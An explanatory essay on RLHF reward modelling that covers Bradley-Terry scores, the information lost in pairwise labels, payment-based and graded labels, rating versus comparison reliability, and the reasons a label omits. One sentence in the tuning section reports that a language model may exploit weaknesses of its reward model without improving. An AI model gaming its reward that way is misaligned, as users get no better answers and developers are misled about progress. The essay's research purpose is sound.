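# What pairwise comparisons and scalar reward models leave out of human judgement

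## How pairwise comparisons are turned into a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. In its most common form, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

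The main reason for using pairwise comparisons is that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one or grade an answer on a fixed scale. However, some of their judgement is never recorded with the choice, and some is lost when many choices are reduced to one number per answer.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public data set of people's feedback on many language models. The request, or prompt, asks who the president of South Africa is. One response, from Flan-T5-XXL, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, and adds that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator (the person or AI system that gives the judgement) preferred the second.

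The training data keeps only the prompt, the two responses and a comparison label. The label records only which response the annotator preferred.

Engineers then build the reward model, usually by copying the language model and replacing its output layer with a small layer that produces a single real number, the scalar reward. In LLaMA 7B, an older model of modest size, the new layer reduces an internal summary of the prompt and response from 4,096 entries to one. Training adjusts the whole network so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.

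In the last stage the language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Write x for the prompt, y for a response, r(x, y) for its scalar reward, π for the language model being tuned and π_ref for the same model before this stage. The aim is then to maximise

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

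where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the number τ sets how heavily drift from the starting model counts. As Liu and colleagues explain, without this penalty the language model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model and get no better in the process.

In the exact solution, tuning multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by e^(d/τ), where d is the gap between their scores. If τ is 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by about 7.4. The effect of tuning therefore depends on the size of the gap as well as on which response scores higher.

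Annotators take no part in this last stage, tuning, so the score is used in place of their judgement on responses that nobody has judged. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard one, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and then 31,000 prompts for tuning, according to Lambert's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with the survey).

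### Origins and present use

The statistics are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone treated a choice between two stimuli as a comparison of noisy readings on a common scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit the formula now in use to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 wanted to estimate the "playing strengths" of tournament competitors. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce tied it to the axiom that the relative likelihood of choosing one option over another does not depend on which other options are present.

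Its use in reinforcement learning dates from 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning a goal from qualitative comparisons instead of numerical rewards (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). The usual reference is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who had people compare stretches of behaviour by agents in Atari games and fitted a reward model to the choices.

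It is harder to say how much of current training still uses such scores. Lambert, in a text dated September 2026, writes that most preference tuning of language models uses Bradley-Terry reward models. But preference tuning has become a smaller part of training, and a growing share of the computation goes to tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained at length on such tasks before a final stage that mixed checkable rewards with preference reward models. Several developers now also train specialist models and merge them by distillation, training one model to match the outputs of the others. Another popular method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but fits the same formula, using a score implicit in the language model's own probabilities, so the limits of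 a single score still apply.

This account comes from Lambert's textbook, which interprets published reports. The developers of the most widely used models do not disclose their full training methods, and Lambert says nobody outside knows how much they rely on human labels and how much on AI labels, but he reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. The preference score now seems to be used mainly where no program can check the answer, as with tone, helpfulness and judgement calls. In those cases a human judgement is likely to involve the most considerations.

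### The formula and its training loss

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", the bar means "given the prompt x", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 0.5. The left-hand side is a choice probability, meaning how often one response wins when many people judge the same pair or one person judges it many times.

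To fit the scores, engineers minimise a loss over all the labels. For a single label, where the annotator chose y_c and rejected y_r, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. For a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but labels that disagree limit the gap. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. When each pair has only one label, the network has to pool labels across similar prompts and responses to get the same effect. A score gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose, which need not match how much better they think the winner is.

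### Why the odds have to multiply

If response A scores 1 above response B, and B scores 1 above response C on the same prompt, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 for A over B and for B over C. A scores 2 above C, so the probability for A over C is 0.88.

The pattern is easier to see in odds. The odds that A is preferred to B are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.72 to 1, and the odds that B is preferred to C are the same. The odds that A is preferred to C are about 7.39 to 1, which is 2.72 times 2.72. The same holds for gaps of any size, because the formula turns a gap into odds of e^gap, so adding gaps multiplies the odds. When each response has a single score, the odds along any chain of comparisons must therefore multiply to the odds between the first and last responses.

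Annotators' preferences don't have to fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score and predicts preferences from the differences between scores. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.78, B to C with probability 0.78, and A to C with probability 0.83. These preferences are not irrational, and they clearly rank the responses A, B, C. But under the model, the first two probabilities imply a third of 0.93, so no set of scores can reproduce all three.

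Fang and colleagues express the Bradley-Terry model's restriction by counting. Among n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own choice probability, but the model has only n − 1 free numbers. Three responses give 3 probabilities and 2 free numbers, and nine responses give 36 and 8. Two responses give one of each, so a score always fits. A data set with only one pair per prompt therefore cannot reveal a misfit within a prompt, whatever the annotators' preferences.

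The count is n − 1 rather than n because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged, and the formula uses only differences. A different amount can be added for each prompt, since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The labels therefore do not determine whether a response scored 4 on a cooking question is better than one scored 2 on a legal question. A trained network will still produce some overall level for each prompt's scores, but that level comes from the architecture and the training run. In principle this does not affect tuning, because a constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels when they are compared. It becomes a problem when someone treats the score as an absolute grade, for example by using one threshold to filter a data set across many prompts.

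A second limit is that a comparison label has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information on average, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If one response has a 0.73 probability of being chosen, the label carries 0.84 bits on average, and at 0.88 it carries 0.53. Rankings add less information than the number of pairs suggests. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. But nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per pair. Even if all 33,000 prompts had come with nine ranked responses, the labels would have held at most about 76 kilobytes in total. A reward model can still work with so little label information because the prompts, the responses and the underlying language model contain far more.

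### What a body of comparisons encodes

Most analyses assume that true scores exist and study how quickly one can estimate them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead from the comparison data, which consists of triplets of a prompt, a winner and a loser. They show that the only preference information in an unlimited supply of triplets is the choice probability of each pair that occurs, meaning the share of comparisons between y and y′ under prompt x that y won. The triplets otherwise show only how often each pair came up. This holds whether people or machines produced the labels.

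A single score can represent these probabilities if and only if each response can be given a positive number h(x, y) such that, for any two responses that annotators compared, the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of their numbers. This is the general form of the rule that odds multiply. The numbers are Zermelo's playing strengths, and the score is the logarithm of h.

Pukdee and colleagues also restate the condition in terms of how a developer builds a data set. If, for each prompt, the winner comes from one pool of responses and the loser from another, and the two draws are independent, then a single score always fits. That score is the logarithm of the response's frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. Conversely, any choice probabilities that a single score can represent could have come from such a process, though the actual data may not have. A developer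 who makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks the independence. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a reason to suspect that a single score won't fit, not as proof, and concede that independence is hard to test on data as complex as text.

Their third result is that when no score fits exactly, training finds the nearest Bradley-Terry model. Up to a constant, the loss is a sum over pairs of the divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair was up for comparison. Which model is nearest therefore depends partly on the choice of pairs. If an exact fit exists, training on enough data finds it.

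The table below uses the three earlier responses to show how much the weights can affect the reward scores. The annotators' preferences stay the same, and only the mix of comparisons changes.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Score gap, A to B and B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True choice probabilities | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | no exact fit |
| Fit, all pairs equally frequent | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
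| Fit, A–C ten times as frequent as each other pair | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Fit, A–C a tenth as frequent as each other pair | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1.22 |

The order of these three is the same in every row, so the differences between rows don't matter to someone who needs only a ranking. They do matter for tuning, which depends on the gaps between scores, and those gaps change by almost half. At τ = 0.5, tuning multiplies the language model's odds of A over B by 5.3 in the third row and 11.5 in the fourth, although no annotator has changed their mind.

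The scores in the second row are the same ones that fit the original example, where the actual choice probabilities were 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, so two different sets of preferences have produced the same scores. Pukdee and colleagues built their experiment on this effect. They took synthetic choice probabilities that a score fits exactly and shifted them around rings of three (A gains on B, B on C, and C on A), which leaves the best-fitting score unchanged. They then trained on up to 131,072 comparisons from each version. The learned scores approached the same target in both, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original data and 0.07 for the altered data. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data, and more data cannot remove the extra error. Because the researchers chose the size of the distortion, the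 experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how large the misfit is in labels from real people.

In their experiments on real data, the researchers instead measured how much the choice of training comparisons affects accuracy on other comparisons. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF and 74.8% after PKU-SafeRLHF, both of which lean towards safety. It was 78.4% after SHP and 82.2% after UltraFeedback itself. The researchers attribute the differences to how well the training pairs cover the distinctions in the test and to the size of the score gaps. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

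### Loss in the label and loss in the score

Judgement drops out of this pipeline in two places, and the remedies differ.

The first is the label. In the South African example, an annotator who cared only about the right name and one who liked the advice to check the sources would give the same label. So would one who found the choice obvious and one who nearly picked the other response. Even unlimited labels on that pair would not tell these annotators apart. In statistical terms, the annotator's reason is not identifiable from those labels. Labels on other pairs may help, such as a pair that compares the correct name alone with the same name plus the caution. Where they do not, a better reward model will not help either, and somebody has to ask the annotators for more information.

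The second place where information is lost is the score. With enough labels, the figures 0.78, 0.78 and 0.83 can all be estimated, and a model with a separate probability for each pair would reproduce them. Recovering this information therefore requires a different model but no new kind of data. Fang and colleagues list several recent methods that estimate the whole table of pair probabilities under looser assumptions.

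A good reason to use a single score is that annotators see only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, usually once each. With a score, every comparison can help predict the others, so labels for A against B and B against C yield a prediction for A against C. A model that fits a separate probability for each pair can't make that prediction until somebody compares A with C.

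## How much better: strength of preference and the reliability of ratings

Comparison labels are ordinal data, which give only an order, while cardinal data also give the size of the differences. Tuning treats the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores as cardinal, although the scores come from ordinal labels. Whether those gaps measure how much better the winner is depends on what produces them.

### Two corrections with the same score gap

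Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Almost every annotator will choose the correct response in both cases, so the two pairs produce the same label and both have a choice probability close to 100%. Collecting more labels would not distinguish the two pairs.

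Suppose 99 of 100 annotators choose the correct version in each pair. Both pairs then have a fitted score gap of the logarithm of 99, about 4.6, and tuning at τ = 0.5 multiplies the language model's odds in favour of the correct version by about 9,800. In a third pair, annotators split 60 to 40 between two ways of telling a patient about a serious diagnosis. The score gap is 0.41, and tuning multiplies the odds by 2.25. This gap is less than a tenth of the gap for the spelling error, even though the choice may matter far more to the patient than a spelling error would.

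*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal error to that value and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. These errors are less likely to reverse a large gap in true value, so more annotators pick the better response when the gap is large. The model therefore infers the size of the gap from how often annotators disagree. This works only if annotators' errors are about the same size for every kind of pair. Spelling mistakes, for example, are easy to see and nobody defends them, so annotators agree almost unanimously even when the difference in value is trivial.

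Reward-model data sets also give very little opportunity to observe disagreement. Each response typically appears in one comparison, and as Whitfill and Slocum point out, nobody can estimate how often a response would win from a single label. By contrast, Sun and colleagues describe data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models, with 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or more than 26,000 votes per model.

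Pooling labels across similar responses can make up for this. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's score gaps approach the true gaps if the true reward varies smoothly and there are enough comparisons. But the proof assumes logistic errors of equal size, so it does not apply to the spelling example.

### The impossibility theorem

The problem becomes serious when a developer has to trade performance on one prompt against performance on another. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 on some scale of value. Model B makes minor improvements on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is much better overall.

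Their theorem concerns algorithms that see only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. No such algorithm can pick the most preferred available model for every possible preference. The proof needs only two prompts:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2.
2. Take two possible developers who agree on the better response to each prompt. One cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers the first model overall. The other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second model.
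3. Both developers would give exactly the same comparison labels, so the algorithm returns the same model to both.
4. That model is the wrong one for one of them.

The argument holds for any number of labels, but it depends on several assumptions. One is that there is a trade-off between prompts. If some available model were best on every prompt, comparison labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence that real training involves trade-offs. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell. This is suggestive, though mislabelled pairs or imperfect training could also have raised the loss on some of them.

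A more important assumption is that the labels contain no noise. If annotators made errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model supposes, an algorithm could infer the size of the gap on each prompt from their choice probabilities and weigh the gaps against each other. The theorem alone therefore doesn't refute ordinary reward modelling. The argument against it also relies on the spelling example, which gives a reason to doubt that the noise in annotators' choices is a good measure of how much a difference matters.

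The theorem also assumes that preferences over models are complete (any two models can be ranked or tied), transitive (no cycles), continuous (no strict priorities) and independent (mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order). Together, these assumptions make a model's value a sum of expected scores over prompts. The preferences are those of one person, the developer, so the theorem doesn't address how to average over people whose preferences differ.

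Sun and colleagues give the best defence of purely ordinal data. If a reward model is used to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same pick as scores of 1, 2 and 300. They drop the Bradley-Terry formula and train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was a winner. In simulations that picked the best of 500 responses, the classifier generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, but it did worse when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

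This is compatible with the theorem, because picking the best response to one prompt doesn't limit the choice for another. When tuning a language model, however, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is averaged over prompts, and all prompts share the same network weights, so the score gaps influence which prompts get better responses.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose a small addition to the usual task. After choosing the better response, the annotator states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay. Training then fits the score gap directly to the stated payment w by minimising

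(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − w)²

If an annotator would pay 10 cents for the spelling correction and 50 dollars for the medical one, the gap in scores for the medical correction should be 500 times the gap for the spelling correction, regardless of how many people agree on either. If we know these payments for every pair of responses, and make some assumptions about money, maximising the average score always selects the most preferred model.

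Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and a public Anthropic data set. They estimated that naming a payment made each label take 6 to 10% longer, but Whitfill and Slocum call this anecdotal and report no measured times. In one high-value example, the annotator's figure was 6.34 for preferring a list of common data structures to a response that was just a spreadsheet error message. The figure was 0.13 for a choice between two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

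A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary labels. This indicates that the payments contain a learnable pattern, but the test favours the first model because it was trained to predict payments. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. That argument is weak, because Bradley-Terry requires logistic errors when people judge a given pair but doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary between pairs.

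Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model they preferred overall. Training with payments favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training with ordinary labels. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The published percentages imply that in 12 of these the annotator liked both models equally, so both methods counted as correct. In the other 36, training with payments favoured the preferred model 32 times and training with ordinary labels did so 4 times. Using strength of preference therefore rarely changed the outcome, but usually improved it when it did. The result may somewhat overstate the benefit, since the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising.

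They also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the full data set:

| Held-out test | Ordinary labels | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response, all pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
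| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payments made the model more accurate on substantive points and less accurate on stylistic ones, as the theory predicts, but did not make it right more often overall. But tossing a coin would score 50% in the first row, and the researchers give no margins of error. The results depend heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a tenth of the penalty, the first row becomes 50.0% against 65.0%, and with two and a half times the penalty both methods score 34.0%. The direction of the weighted results is the same at all three settings, but their size is unreliable.

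In a separate simulation, a reward model replaced the annotators and supplied exact score gaps. Training on those gaps produced a 50% higher average reward than training on the winners alone. This shows how much accurate cardinal data would help, but not whether people can provide it.

### Sincerity and the value of a dollar

Nobody in the study paid for a response. Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier economics findings that hypothetical and real payments do not differ much. But their annotators were pricing answers to other people's questions, which is unlike deciding whether to buy something.

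If every annotator doubled every payment, all the score gaps would double and the preferred model would stay the same. Exaggeration does damage when it varies with the subject. Annotators can name a large sum for correct medical advice without having to pay it, and doing so sounds responsible, so safety improvements could end up with inflated values. The pay scheme may also have distorted the answers. Annotators earned about 15 dollars an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess the typical answer instead of reporting their own.

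Another difficulty is that the proof assumes each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. A dollar can also be worth more to one person than to another. A rich annotator might offer 50 dollars for an improvement and a poorer one only 5, though both care about it equally. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, a measure of how much they vary. Payments of 1, 2 and 3 dollars from one annotator then count the same as 10, 20 and 30 from another.

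This removes differences in wealth, but it also removes real differences in concern. An annotator who thinks most of the improvements are trivial gets the same spread of values as one who thinks many are vital. If annotators see different prompts, a batch of recipes can also get the same spread as a batch of medical questions. Assigning prompts at random would address the differences between batches, but not the loss of real differences in concern. The data set also mixes two scales, because some labels give values in dollars and others give them relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

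### How reliably people compare and score

Even simple choices are not very reliable. On a small set of shared examples, the annotators in the 2025 payment study agreed about 67% of the time. This is the agreement we would expect if, in every pair, each annotator independently had about a 79% chance of picking one particular option. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found slightly lower agreement, 62.7%, between one annotator and the majority view of three others, with ties allowed and half a point given when only one side called a tie.

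The usual argument for comparisons is that asking for numbers would make this worse. In principle, numbers should be at least as good, since two scores can be turned into a choice but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to compare the same items in pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors.

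| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
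| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

In every task, people made fewer errors when they compared two things than when they scored each one. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare things by scoring each one and checking which number is higher, because then the two error rates should match.

The first two rows are the most relevant to language models because they involve judgements of quality with no known answer. In these rows, "error" means disagreement between workers, and the advantage of comparing is only 2 and 5 percentage points. The saving in time is also smaller than it looks, because workers who compared saw the items in pairs and so gave about half as many answers. Each choice took roughly 50 seconds for taglines and 10 for search results, while each rating took roughly 34 and 9 seconds. None of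 the tasks involved reading two long responses.

Even if comparisons produce fewer errors per judgement, they may not give better final scores, because a choice carries less information than a number. Shah and colleagues prove that for n judgements of d items, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to dσ²/n in both formats, where σ is the noise in a single judgement. Which format has the smaller error therefore depends on the noise, not on the size of the data set. Their upper bound for comparisons has an extra factor that grows when the true gaps are large relative to the noise. In that case, as in the spelling problem, almost everyone makes the same choice, which gives little information about the size of the gap.

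The bounds are too loose to give a cut-off, so the researchers recommend a small trial of both formats on questions with known answers. In their trial, they repeatedly drew five workers per format for three of the tasks. Comparisons recovered the order better each time. For city distances, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.09 for scores. Comparisons also recovered the numerical values better for distances and pitch, but the two formats performed almost equally well for spelling mistakes. The researchers had rescaled both sets of estimates to the true range, which gave the comparisons information that they do not contain.

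*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) later reanalysed the same data and found stronger statistical evidence in the more subjective tasks (taglines, search results and ages) that direct choices differ from choices derived from scores. For subjective qualities, the format of the question may therefore affect which item people prefer, not just how reliably they report it.

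### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Bansal and colleagues tested this with language-model responses. Some workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, while others saw the same responses in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the 500 pairs. Most of these disagreements were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

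Different people worked on the two formats, so ordinary disagreement between annotators accounts for some of the disagreement between them. If a tie in only one format counts as half an agreement, the two formats agree 63% of the time, about as often as people using the same format (62.7%). This is imperfect evidence that format makes no difference, because each format's result pooled three people's judgements and should have been more stable than one person's choice. The researchers also gave both tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which removes the difference between annotators. It too picked opposite winners in more than a third of the pairs for which it produced a winner in both formats, so the format itself seems to matter, at least for that older model.

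The ratings also separated responses less well than direct comparison did, producing ties in 40.8% of the pairs compared with 30.9%. Human raters gave many responses the top score of 7, which left them no way to score a better response higher.

The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. A study that evaluates reward models only through pairwise choices may therefore favour training on pairwise choices.

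Comparisons cost less than ratings when people make them, but more when language models do. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 24,600 ratings cost 150 dollars, or about 0.6 cents each, while its 46,500 comparisons cost 600 dollars, or about 1.3 cents each. The comparisons cost more partly because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders.

Developers can combine ratings and comparisons. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, report that most earlier studies favour comparisons, but they propose using both. Their model puts the two on one scale by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item on the border between good and bad, and estimates the position of that border from the data. In simulations with a fixed budget, the combination beat either format alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items.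 Ratings can find the good items using little of the budget, and comparisons can separate the ones that ratings leave tied at the top. The simulations used synthetic judgements, so they do not show how well the method handles the conflicts that Bansal and colleagues found.

### Graded preference labels

A more common compromise keeps the comparison but lets annotators say that a response is slightly better, better or significantly better. This avoids both money and scores for single responses. The difficulty is deciding what the grades mean numerically. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods that set the numbers by hand.

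For Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a margin from the score gap before computing the loss. The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A significantly better response must then score 3 points higher than its rival to reach the same loss as a negligibly better one with no lead. The developers of HelpSteer2, a public preference data set, instead multiplied the loss by up to 3, so that a strong preference counts as much as three weak ones. A third method assigns each grade a choice probability, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which sets target score gaps of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

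Afsharrad and colleagues learn the numbers from the labels. Their model adds noise to a pair's score gap and assigns a grade according to which cut-points the result falls between. Suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3. A pair with a gap of 2 will most likely be graded "better", with a probability of about 0.35, but the noise could give it any other grade. Training adjusts the cut-points and the reward model together. The researchers report results as good as or better than those of the hand-set methods. Their model predicted about 85% of held-out labels to within one grade, though this is a lenient test.

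Graded labels can separate the spelling correction from the medical one if annotators grade them differently, but they may not. Someone who sees only two versions of a sentence could reasonably call the correctly spelled one "significantly better" by the standards of that prompt. The method also uses the same cut-points for every prompt, which assumes that "significantly better" means a similar gap everywhere. The top grade has no upper limit, so an improvement worth 100 and one worth 1,000 get the same label. Learning the cut-points does not turn the grades into a measure of value, because the unit of the scale still comes from the noise in annotators' answers.

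### Comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues see no theoretical need to compare only responses to the same prompt, and they suggest also comparing responses to different prompts. Their main argument is that annotators should make fewer mistakes on such pairs. Two responses from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good and so hard to rank, while responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In one of their worked examples, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly, and this rises to 78% if the spread in quality doubles.

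They tested the idea on two data sets and six language models, with 40,000 labels per reward model. Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. The benefit mostly disappeared when those responses differed widely. However, the annotators were other reward models, which can compare any two responses because they give each one a number. A person may not be able to say clearly whether a good pancake recipe is better than a mediocre explanation of tenancy law.

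Such comparisons could also help with the two-prompt problem in Whitfill and Slocum's proof. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses in this order: correct medical advice, a correctly spelled essay, the same essay with a spelling error, dangerous medical advice. Both versions of the essay fall between the two pieces of advice, so the gap between the pieces of advice must be larger than the gap between the essays. The annotator has shown which correction matters more without giving a number. If the order were instead correct advice, correct essay, dangerous advice, misspelled essay, we could not tell which gap is larger.

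Sun and colleagues did not test this use; they judged each reward model by the responses it picked for single prompts. A more direct approach would be to ask the annotator which of the two errors they would rather fix. The answer is still ordinal, but it provides the information that the algorithm in the proof lacks. The theorem rules out success when each comparison is confined to one prompt, but it does not establish how well people can answer questions that span two.

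## Why one response was preferred: the reasons a label omits

Even if annotators could report exactly how much better one response is than another, a developer would not know what made it better. Someone who would pay 5 dollars for a correct answer with clear headings may value the correctness or the headings. The developer cannot tell which from the amount, but the reason affects what that person would choose when the next correct answer has no headings.

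### The argument premise by premise

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, turn this into a general objection to learning values from preferences. The two papers have two authors in common, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A preference ordering records which options a person ranks above others, but not why.
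2. How the person's judgement carries over to a new case depends on why they made it.
3. The ordering of the old cases therefore doesn't settle the new case on its own.

Edelman and colleagues describe someone who ranks career above relationships. The ranking is the same whether the person is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. It also doesn't record why someone holds a value, as when a person values honesty because it enables trust.

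They add that an ordering could hold such reasons if the list of options were impractically large. We could split the career option into three versions, in which the family approves of the career, disapproves of it or never hears about it. A person who acts under pressure would rank these versions differently, while an ambitious person would rank them the same. A complete ordering of options described in this much detail would reveal the reason and already include every new case. Nobody can collect such an ordering, so the argument is about what a limited set of comparisons leaves undetermined.

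For the second premise, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" means only that one option ranks above another, while words like "helpful" and "honest" both describe a response and evaluate it. They argue that people construct their preferences from these richer judgements. A model that lacks them is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse. Endorsement is a stricter test than prediction, since a system might correctly predict that a person will keep scrolling through a feed without having learned anything the person would endorse.

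The conclusion follows, but it holds for any learner with limited evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that the person likes apples more. An absurd explanation that fits the purchases equally well is that they assign a value of 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Every method of learning from choices needs some assumption to rule out such explanations, so the dispute is over whether the assumptions behind reward models are good enough.

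### An example with accuracy and length

Suppose a reward model scores responses on two qualities, accuracy and length, by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. In every training pair, one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and annotators choose it 88% of the time. The model then has to compare two new responses, one of which is one unit more accurate but one unit shorter than the other.

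| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Preferred response wins in training pairs | More accurate but shorter response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three sets of weights fit the training data equally well because each gives a score gap of 2. Any other weights that add up to 2 also fit, such as 5 and −3. More labels on pairs like these would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help determine the individual weights. With the penalty setting used earlier, τ = 0.5, tuning would multiply the odds of the short, accurate response by about 55, leave them unchanged, or divide them by about 55, depending on the row.

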